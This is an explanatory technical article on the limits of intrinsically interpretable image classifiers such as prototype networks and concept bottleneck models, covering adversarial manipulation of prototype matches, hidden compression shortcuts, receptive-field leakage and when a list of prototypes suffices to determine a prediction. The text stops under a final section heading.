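# The limits of intrinsically interpretable models: when built-in explanations are incomplete, misleading, too complex or open to manipulation

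## What is an intrinsically interpretable model, and what does its explanation promise?

An intrinsically interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. Most neural networks have no such built-in explanation. An image classifier turns pixels into a label through millions of multiplications and additions, and few of the intermediate numbers have a meaning a person could name. Researchers can train the network as usual and then run a separate method on it to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the pixels or a short rule that imitates the network's outputs. Alternatively, they can build the network so that every prediction is computed from something a person can read, such as comparisons with example pictures or scores for named features.

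Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish intrinsically interpretable models from post-hoc explanations by whether editing the readable part directly changes the output. It does in an intrinsically interpretable model, because the model uses the readable part to compute its prediction. Editing a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map, has no effect on the network's output.

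### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for built-in explanations in decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis, where errors can do serious harm. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the original model somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere could replace it, and the user does not know where they differ. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases.

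An explanation can also match a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A rule that mentions race can therefore reproduce the scores of a model that never uses it, so the fitted model doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race.

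Rudin's other example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected an image-recognition network's output. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps may correctly show where the relevant pixels are, but they don't show what the network did with those pixels.

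Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three if-then rules with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests that such rules might exist elsewhere because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one.

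This is a strong argument for tables of data, where a person can read the entire model in a few seconds. It applies less easily to photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short rule about pixels would help nobody. Rudin grants that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. She suggests copying how experts explain their judgements about images to each other, by pointing at parts of the picture. Her example is a network she built with colleagues.

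### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a new photograph with stored parts of old ones. The usual test for ProtoPNet and its successors is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

The computation starts with a backbone, a standard convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs. It turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents the corresponding region of the picture. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

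ProtoPNet also stores 10 prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a grid cell. For every prototype, the model calculates the squared distance $d$ to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score drops steeply as the vectors move apart. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype appears somewhere in the picture.

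A linear layer then multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight for each species and adds up the products, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. Both scores are weighted and added to the woodpecker total. The explanation consists of the matched regions, the prototypes and the points.

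The prototypes get their pictures during training. Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the linear layer stays fixed with a weight of +1 between each prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, one penalty pulls at least one region of each training picture towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes all its regions away from prototypes of the wrong species. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from a training picture of the same species, so the prototype matches a real patch that the software can show. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement does not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the winning species leads by enough. Finally, training refits the linear layer with a penalty that drives the weights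 between each prototype and other species towards zero.

To draw a box around the patch, the software enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and frames the pixels in the top 5%. The box is only for display and plays no part in the prediction, which uses the score.

Adding prototypes reduces accuracy little, if at all. Chen and colleagues tested six backbones on cropped CUB pictures and compared each ProtoPNet with the same network without prototypes. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.2% with ResNet-34 and rose from 75.1% to 78.0% with VGG-19. The largest loss among the six was 3.5 percentage points.

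*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, lists three reasons researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but not that the prototypes are meaningful. The backbone is as opaque as any other network, and two patches can be close together in its latent space without looking alike to a person.

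Later designs change one piece or another:

- Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged prototypes as yes-or-no questions in a decision tree, ProtoTree, which needs about 200 prototypes for CUB and asks 8 questions about an average photograph.
- Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, pushed each patch towards a single prototype, let classes share prototypes, and allowed only weights of zero or more, most of them zero. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, every prototype slightly influences every class, as *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) notes.
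- Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, gave their ProtoViT a newer type of backbone, the vision transformer, and built each prototype from several small parts that can shift position.

### Concept bottleneck models

The other large family, concept bottleneck models (CBMs), explains its classifications with words instead of pictures. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes both families as networks that map their latent vectors to a list of readable numbers and classify from that list. The numbers are similarities to patches in a prototype network and scores for named concepts in a CBM.

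Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea and made it work with modern networks. Their leading example is a knee x-ray. A concept encoder $g$ scores ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a grade of arthritis. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so the x-ray $x$ can influence the grade only through the ten scores. Training needs examples with both kinds of annotation, the concepts and the label, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways to go about it:

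- In independent training, the two halves never meet. The label predictor learns from the true concept annotations, although in use it will receive the encoder's scores.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once. The model minimises the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

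For the birds, the concepts come from CUB's 312 attribute labels, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels are noisy because each came from one crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and where one person saw a red belly, another saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have. As a result, all training photographs of a species carry identical concept labels, even when the relevant part is hidden or males and females differ.

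| Model on CUB | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. The ordinary network identifies species more accurately, but a probe recovers the concepts less reliably from its internal numbers. Joint training closes most of the accuracy gap because it lets the encoder adjust the concept scores to help predict the species. This also means a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage.

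A CBM also lets users correct its concept scores. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one score, and the model recomputes its grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true values from the dataset, which assumes an expert who never misidentifies a concept. On the knees, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting just two concepts brought the typical error down from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. Independent models gained most, because their label predictors were trained on true concepts.

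Koh and colleagues trained one knee model jointly with a very small $\lambda$. When they replaced its concept scores with the correct values, its error rose slightly. Its label predictor had evidently adapted to scores that did not quite match the concepts they were named after.

An intervention also shows only how the model behaves. "With a wider joint space, the model would have predicted milder arthritis" can be true even if widening the joint space would not help the patient.

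CBMs need costly annotations and lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. The lecture slides of the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) present several variants that address these problems. A concept embedding model stores two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a blend of them. The user sees only the mixing proportion. In a label-free CBM, a language model proposes the concepts, which are features for recognising each class, and a second model that handles both text and images scores the pictures against them. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network. The prediction runs through this new layer, so the explanation is not post-hoc despite the model's name, though designers can add a second path around the layer when the concepts are insufficient.

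The approach has now reached language models. A survey by Gao and colleagues sorts this work into five design principles, one of which includes concept bottlenecks. Some concept bottleneck models also have a path that bypasses the concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsically interpretable, but say they trade some fidelity for capability.

### Faithful, sufficient, plausible, simulatable

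People want several things from an explanation, but often use the word "interpretable" without distinguishing them. A faithful explanation states what the prediction actually depended on. A sufficient explanation states facts that guarantee the prediction, whatever else is true of the input. A plausible explanation seems like a good reason to a person. A simulatable explanation lets a person work out the model's output.

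An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. A rule about race that reproduces most of a model's recidivism scores is largely simulatable, because a reader can use it to predict most of the outputs, but it is not faithful if the model never uses race. The saliency map for the husky is plausible when viewed without the flute map, but it is not sufficient, because the same map goes with both labels. A printout of every weight in an ordinary neural network, together with the input, is faithful and sufficient but useless to any reader.

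In ProtoPNet's woodpecker example, the head and wing scores did enter the total, and a birdwatcher would accept a matching head and wing as reasons. But the total has other terms, and 199 other species have their own totals, so these two matches do not guarantee the answer. A list of all 2,000 scores with their weights would determine the prediction, but nobody would add it up by hand. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. ProtoTree's eight questions are close to that, and Nauta and colleagues present simulatability as one of its advantages, since a person could print out the whole tree.

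Building the explanation into the model therefore guarantees faithfulness in a narrow sense, which is that the model used the numbers shown. A post-hoc method cannot guarantee this. But a built-in explanation does not guarantee that the numbers are enough to determine the label, that a person can follow them, or that the picture or word beside each number describes what made it high.

Researchers still disagree about which of these properties a model needs to count as interpretable. Rudin thinks that no all-purpose definition can exist, because each field needs something different. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, reply that without a definition nobody can say how to build such a model, and they propose one. They call a model interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer into human terms always gives the same result as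 translating the input into human terms and letting the user reason to an answer. On this view interpretability comes in degrees, and a model can be interpretable to a radiologist but not to her patient. Checking every input is infeasible, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible versions. The check becomes feasible only if a small set of concepts contains all the information relevant to the label.

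A year later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that predicting the output is necessary but not enough. Among other conditions, they require the model's concepts to mean what the user's concepts mean, so "red" in the model must apply to the things that a person calls red. That seems right, and it is a demanding condition for the networks described here because their training doesn't measure meaning directly. It rewards a CBM for scores that agree with the annotations and a ProtoPNet for vectors that lie close together.

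### Four ways to fail

Explanations from these models can be incomplete. A display of the best-matching prototypes omits the other terms of the sum, and a list of concepts may lack the feature that decided the case. Explanations can also be misleading, when a patch or a name suggests a reason other than the one that raised the score. They can be too complex to follow, as with a linear label predictor that connects 112 attributes to 200 species and so has 22,400 weights. And they are open to manipulation, because someone can change what the underlying vectors encode while the patches, names and weights shown to the user look much the same.

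## Does a prototype network judge similarity as a person does?

A prototype network matches patches that are close together in latent space. Showing these pairs is useful only if the reader can see why the network matched them, and closeness in latent space does not guarantee that.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turned this worry into a testable condition. The network must give two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person. They argue that when a birdwatcher points at two heads and calls them alike, her listener understands because both people find heads similar for the same reasons. If the network's score depends on something else, the reader has to look for it in the latent vectors. An opaque backbone produces those vectors, so the reader is no better off than with an ordinary network.

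The condition fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look nothing alike, or a low score to patches that a person can barely tell apart. Hoffmann and colleagues produced both failures.

### A head on a stomach

They trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three different backbones, following the original recipe. Then they took test photographs that the networks classified correctly and chose a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They searched for a faint change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match somewhere absurd. If $S$ is the set of grid cells where the prototype matched and $T$ is the set of cells where it should match instead, the search maximises

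$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} s_{ij}(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} s_{ij}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with } |\delta|\le \tfrac{8}{255}\text{ everywhere,}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the prototype's similarity score in cell $(i,j)$. The search takes 40 small steps, and each step nudges the pixels in whichever direction raises this difference. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, no colour value moves by more than 8, which people don't notice.

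In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received before, but still named the right species. They attacked 200 correctly classified pictures, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each and counting a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

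Unusual noise upsets every neural network, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call this result "not overly surprising". When they aimed noise of the same strength at the label instead, the accuracy of the same two networks fell to 0%. Someone who knows the right answer can notice a wrong label. But when the noise targets the explanation, the label stays right, so checking accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Somebody has to craft the noise, though, so a user who trusts the source of the pictures could reasonably disregard this experiment.

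### Compression as an unnamed reason

The other experiment is harder to dismiss because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all their pictures as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves traces that people can barely see. They left the pictures of the other 100 species unchanged and trained three new ProtoPNets on the mixture. The same kind of difference could arise by accident if the pictures of some classes came from a different source.

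Next they took test pictures of the compressed species, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and fed in the uncompressed original. In their examples the prototype's score dropped sharply, though a person would see the same bird in both pictures. The scores did not all shrink by the same factor, and the top few prototypes for the compressed picture were generally not the top few for the original.

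| Backbone | Test pictures compressed as in training | Uncompressed test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These accuracies show how much the networks relied on the traces. The two columns differ only in the pictures of half the species. If accuracy on the other half stayed near 80%, the networks recognised fewer than one in five pictures of the species whose compression had been removed. When those pictures were compressed, the networks were more accurate than the ProtoPNets trained on clean pictures, which reached 75.8% to 79.6%. This makes sense because the traces narrow the choice from 200 species to 100.

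None of this appeared in the explanation. A reader saw two bird patches side by side with a high similarity score, and would naturally attribute the score to the bird's shape or colour. The display contains only pictures and numbers, so it cannot show that two patches match partly because both are compressed.

People use interpretable models partly to catch shortcuts like this one, but here the explanation hid it by pointing to the bird's head. An ordinary network would probably have learned the same shortcut, but it wouldn't have come with such an explanation. A perfect link between compression and species is an extreme case. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images has the same effect, though they tested only JPEG compression. They worry more about medicine than about birds, because anyone can notice a nonsensical match on a bird but few people can on a scan.

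### The box and the whole picture

Even on a clean photograph, the box around a match may not show where the score came from. Each cell of ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid corresponds by position to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224-by-224 picture. Suppose one cell near the top has the highest score for a head prototype. The software enlarges the 49 scores into a smooth map the size of the picture and draws a box around the highest 5% of pixels, about 2,500. If these pixels lie together, the reader sees a box about 50 pixels wide around the head.

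The vector in that cell depends on far more than those pixels. A typical convolutional layer computes each cell from a 3-by-3 block of cells in the layer before it, so each added layer extends a cell's reach by one cell in every direction. After three such layers on the 7-by-7 grid, the central cell depends on all 49 positions. A corner cell needs six layers, or fewer in practice, because earlier layers have already spread information between positions. The part of the picture that can influence a cell is called its receptive field.

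In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated receptive fields exactly. For most backbones in earlier prototype networks, the average receptive field was 100% of the picture, and the smallest was about 70%, for VGG-19. The score for a box around 5% of the pixels can therefore depend on nearly all of them. They also object to the smooth enlargement because it makes 49 numbers look like a separate measurement for every pixel.

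Carmichael and colleagues tested the maps by starting from random noise and restoring the original pixels, from most to least important according to the map, until the prototype's score recovered. With a good map, a few pixels should be enough. For a shortened VGG-19 whose receptive field covers 22.8% of the image, the usual enlarged map needed 99.9% of the pixels, while a map they built from the receptive fields needed 21.4%.

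A receptive field only limits which pixels a cell can depend on, so a cell that could depend on every pixel might still depend mostly on nearby ones. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the pixels outside the box matter. For each CUB test picture, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its map, which is more generous than the original 5%. They then searched for a change to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, no such change could work.

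The experiment used four models with a ResNet-34 backbone: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet. In ProtoPool, classes share prototypes. TesNet measures similarity by projecting a latent vector onto the prototype instead of by the distance between them.

| Model | Average fall in the prototype's score | Average shift of the box | Accuracy before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
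| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6%, 75.8% |

The shift is the part of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 more prototypes from wrong species also outscored the attacked prototype after the change.

These effects are real but moderate. ProtoPNet kept three quarters of its score under a deliberate attack on the image outside the box, and TesNet's score hardly changed. Sacha and colleagues think the main reason is TesNet's way of measuring similarity, because the model did just as well without its special training penalties.

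Newer prototype networks often use vision transformers, and the problem looks much worse in those that do. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and in every layer each patch takes in information from all the others. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much such models rely on this mixing. They gave the network each region named in the explanation with every other patch removed, and had the model classify from the results. If the explanation located the evidence correctly, little should change. They also painted over each region with the picture's average colour and measured how much evidence the model still credited to it.

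| Model | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining | Evidence left after painting over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |

All four models have transformer backbones. ProtoPFormer is a prototype network designed for transformers, and PDiscoFormer divides the bird into parts, then classifies it from them.

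The second column is not an entirely fair test, because the networks were trained only on whole pictures, not isolated fragments. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer then recovered almost all of its original accuracy, so its parts contain enough information to identify the bird, although the original model also used information from elsewhere in the picture. The other three stayed far below their original accuracy. ProtoViT's near-zero result is also partly due to how it chooses its regions. It reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger parts that they had found themselves.

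The last column also needs careful reading, because ProtoPNet's formula gives even a poor match a positive score, so some "evidence" would remain whatever the network did. Tomczyk and colleagues also built two versions of their own model with the same parts and scoring. When they painted over a part, the version that mixes information between patches kept 86.0% of the part's evidence and the version that doesn't kept 5.9%, so the mixing explains most of the effect. A patch of plain colour was enough to produce it, without specially crafted noise.

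A network can reasonably use context to classify birds accurately. People also use context, and recognise a dark dot as an eye more easily when there is a beak next to it. But the network's explanation is still misleading, because it presents the box as the only source of evidence. A reader who wants to know whether the bird's surroundings influenced the answer would take a box on the head to mean that they didn't.

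### Do prototypes have one meaning?

A reader also has to work out what a prototype stands for in general. If it matches heads in some pictures and wings in others, a single example patch will mislead. Purity, one of several measures of this consistency, is the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show their most common body part. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) reports purity on CUB of 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool and 0.13 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net did better, with 0.63 on a ResNet-50 backbone and 0.84 on the newer ConvNeXt.

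Michalski and colleagues then tried to repair the mixed prototypes of PIP-Net. Their method, YoursProtoP, looks for prototypes whose best patches form two separate clusters in latent space, copies such a prototype, and trains each copy on one cluster. Splitting the ten most suspicious prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on a synthetic dataset of cartoon-like birds, accuracy fell as they split more prototypes.

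They also asked 18 people to judge the ten most suspicious bird prototypes. The participants called 91.7% of them inconsistent and found 88.3% of the splits an improvement. The 91.7% figure shows that the method is good at finding mixed prototypes, but not that most of PIP-Net's prototypes are mixed, because nobody judged the rest.

A stricter measure counts a prototype as consistent only if it lands on the same annotated body part in at least 80% of the pictures. Carmichael and colleagues report a score of 24.9% for ProtoPNet with a convolutional backbone. Tomczyk and colleagues use a transformer backbone and a version of the same measure, and report 2.5 for ProtoPNet, 30.0 for ProtoViT and 49.2 for PDiscoFormer. These scores can't be combined into one ranking because the backbones differ, but ProtoPNet does badly with both.

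Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They found that the latent vectors in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool overlap heavily and seem to encode general shape and colour more than distinct body parts. PIP-Net separated its prototypes best, and they changed least under mild disturbances, including slightly higher brightness, light blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality. This stability fits PIP-Net's training, which pushes two altered views of the same patch towards the same prototype. Schlinge and colleagues did not use the best training settings for each model, and accuracy on CUB was only 67% to 74%, so better-trained versions might do better.

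Most of these measures check where the box lands, so they have the same location problem. A prototype's box can land on the head in every picture even when its score comes from somewhere else. A high consistency score helps a reader trying to name the prototype, but it doesn't show what the network responded to.

### Repairs and what they cost

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to defend against crafted noise with adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training pictures. With ResNet-18, the share of pictures on which they could move a prototype fell from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3%. With ResNet-34, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few users would accept such a loss of accuracy when the explanation still fails on about a third of attacked pictures.

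Compression is easier to deal with. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training picture with a probability of one half, whatever its species, so compression traces no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within two points of the original ProtoPNets. The scores became steadier, but still varied somewhat. However, the designer has to know about the nuisance in advance, and the explanation doesn't help to find it.

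To address the location problem, Sacha and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They added an alignment loss, which compares the similarity map for a whole picture with the map for the same picture when everything outside a prototype's best-matching area is blacked out, and penalises any difference. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise. Together, these changes cut the average fall in ProtoPNet's score from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering its accuracy, but processing each picture twice makes training about 40% longer. Using only the random rectangles cut the fall to 5.0% and adds almost no training time. ProtoPool's average fall improved only from 11.2% to 8.4%, and the strongest setting reduced ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%.

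Training of this kind reduces outside influence but can't rule it out. Carmichael and colleagues limit it through the architecture instead. Their PixPNet takes its latent vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, where the receptive field is still small, and shows the exact region behind each score.

| PixPNet backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 9.7% | 75.3% |
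| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". That holds for the versions with large receptive fields, which roughly match the 80.2% they list for ProtoPNet. But the most accurate version has a receptive field of 100%, so its prototypes can still depend on the whole picture. Only the version in the first row has regions about the size of a body part, roughly 70 pixels square, and it is more than six points less accurate than the version in the last row.

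IsoPartFormer, the model that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, seems to offer a better trade-off. It divides the bird into six parts without using part annotations, and a vision transformer encodes each part with all other patches removed. Some evidence lies in combinations, such as a certain head with a certain wing, so the model also encodes pairs of parts. Each part and each pair gets a score for its similarity to a learned prototype of the species, and the species total is the exact sum of these scores. The evidence in a part's score therefore can't come from another part. On CUB, the largest version reaches 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the same model without isolation. Across the three datasets where this was compared, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

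The scores also predict the effect of removing a part. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 pictures and compared the effect on the prediction with the contribution listed in the explanation. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. For the older prototype and part-based models, it was between 0.11 and 0.34.

The rest of the picture still has some influence, because the model needs the whole picture to decide where one part ends and the next begins, and it weights each part by its share of the bird's area. Both are minor compared with the leaks in older models.

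Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, give up on boxes altogether. Their model, FaCT, uses layers without constant terms, so that the whole network can be written as

$$f(x)=\tilde W(x)\,x,$$

a matrix $\tilde W(x)$ multiplied by the input. Partway through, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the latent vector at each position as a combination of at most 32 concepts from a learned dictionary of thousands, and the rest of the network uses only this combination. The score for a class is then an exact sum of contributions from concepts, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, for example, a concept for yellow supplies 4.3% of the class score. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the cost in accuracy is less than 3%.

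FaCT does not tie a concept to one region, and its sums guarantee less than IsoPartFormer's isolation because the matrix $\tilde W(x)$ depends on the whole picture. Changing a background pixel can change the contribution of a pixel on the bus, even though the contributions still add up exactly.

With either model, the network may still measure similarity differently from the reader. IsoPartFormer guarantees that the score for a head came from the head, but an opaque transformer still turns the head into a vector. If all the training pictures of one species were compressed, the head region would contain compression artifacts too. The network could then match heads by those artifacts, and the explanation would again show two similar heads.

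## Do the prototypes shown settle the prediction, and how many would?

Even if a high similarity score always meant that two patches look alike to a person, the list of prototypes shown to the user could still be insufficient to determine the prediction, because the scores left off the list also affect it. *Beyond $L_2$* notes that the usual list for ProtoPNet has a fixed length, in practice ten, the number of prototypes per class.

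### Two penguins, one explanation

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with the example of an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
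| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

If the display shows only the best match, it can give the same explanation for two different predictions. The network labels photograph A a royal penguin, by 115 to 47. The user reads "royal beak, similarity 8" and can infer that no other prototype scored above 8. Photograph B has the same best match with the same score, but the network labels it an emperor, by 137 to 115.

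Photograph B would be odd if it showed a single bird, since the bird would have two kinds of beak, but a picture of both species side by side could plausibly produce such scores.

### Testing the worst case

To check whether a list settles the label, Soria and colleagues treat every score that is not on it as unknown. In ProtoPNet such a score can't be below 0, and it can't be above the lowest score on the list, because the list contains the highest ones. For each rival class $k$, they then choose the unknown scores that help $k$ most against the predicted class $c$:

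$$a_j=\begin{cases}\text{the highest possible value} & \text{if } w_{jk}\ge w_{jc}\\ \text{the lowest possible value} & \text{if } w_{jk}<w_{jc}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_j$ is the score of prototype $j$, and $w_{jk}$ and $w_{jc}$ are its weights for the two classes. Because the class totals are weighted sums, no other scores within the limits can help the rival more. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list guarantees the label.

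If the list for photograph A contains only the royal beak, each of the other four scores could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the royal crests score 0 and the other three score 8. Emperor then wins by 216 to 120, so the list does not settle the prediction.

The neck patch has the next-highest score, 3. Adding it to the list limits the remaining three scores to at most 3. In the new worst case, the crests score 0, while the emperor beak and the black back score 3 each. Royal wins by 95 to 81, so these two prototypes settle the label.

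The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it helps to guarantee "royal" because its score is now known to be only 3, which also limits everything below it. A sufficient explanation can therefore contain facts that nobody would give as reasons for the label.

Soria and colleagues call such a list an abductive latent explanation. "Abductive" is the usual word in logic-based research for a sufficient explanation, and "latent" means that the conditions concern the network's internal vectors instead of the pixels. Formally, let $f$ be the backbone, $\kappa(x)$ the label of an input $x$, and $\phi_E$ the condition that an input shares the stated facts $E$ with the explained picture $v$. If $v$ has the label $c$, then $E$ is an abductive latent explanation when

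$$\phi_E(f(x),f(v))\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=c\qquad\text{for every input } x.$$

Researchers had already computed explanations of this kind from pixels. A set of pixels can guarantee a label, but it means little to a reader, and finding one for a neural network generally requires slow logic solvers. Facts about prototypes are easier to understand, and the worst-case test uses only simple arithmetic.

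### Three ways to build the list

Soria and colleagues' simplest algorithm, top-k, is the procedure from the penguin example. It adds prototypes in order of score, highest first, until the prediction holds even in the worst case.

The other two algorithms also use the positions of the prototypes in latent space. These positions are fixed after training, so the distance from a patch to one prototype limits the patch's distance to every other prototype. Each stated fact is now a pair of one patch and one prototype, with the distance between them.

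One of these algorithms relies on the triangle inequality. For a patch $z$ and prototypes $p$ and $q$,

$$|d(z,p)-d(p,q)|\;\le\; d(z,q)\;\le\; d(z,p)+d(p,q).$$

If a patch is at distance 1 from a head prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a wing prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the wing prototype. By ProtoPNet's formula, which uses squared distances, the patch's similarity to the wing prototype is between 0.03 and 0.06. The explanation can leave out this score because it can hardly affect the prediction.

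The hypersphere algorithm combines the patch's distances to several prototypes. One distance places the patch on a sphere around that prototype, and two place it where two spheres meet. If two prototypes are 6 apart and the patch is 5 from each, it lies 4 from their midpoint. The algorithm encloses the possible positions in a ball. Each further distance either shrinks the ball or leaves it unchanged.

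Both geometric algorithms add the closest pairs until the worst case passes the test. They then try removing each pair and keep it only if the test would fail without it.

### How long sufficient explanations are

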